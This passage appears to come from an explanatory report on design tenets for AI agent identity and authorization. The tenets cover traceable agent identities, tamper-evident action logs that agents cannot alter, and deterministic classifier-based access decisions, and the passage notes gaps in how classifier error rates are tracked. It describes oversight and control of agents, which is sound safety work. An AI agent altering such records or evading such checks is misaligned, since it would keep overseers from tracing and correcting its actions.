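*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October, gave more definite guidance. Its ten tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and call for a tamper-evident record of its actions that the agent cannot alter, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and it has not yet published its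 practice guide with worked examples.

The tenets also call for deterministic access decisions, which is awkward for a system that relies on a classifier. To address this, the classifier could produce only a score, which a fixed rule would compare with the threshold. The same recorded score would then always lead to the same decision, though the classifier might still score the same request differently later. The February paper does not mention scores, thresholds or error rates, so an organisation that logged only what the paper covers could trace who authorised a deletion but couldn't work out how often its classifier is wrong.
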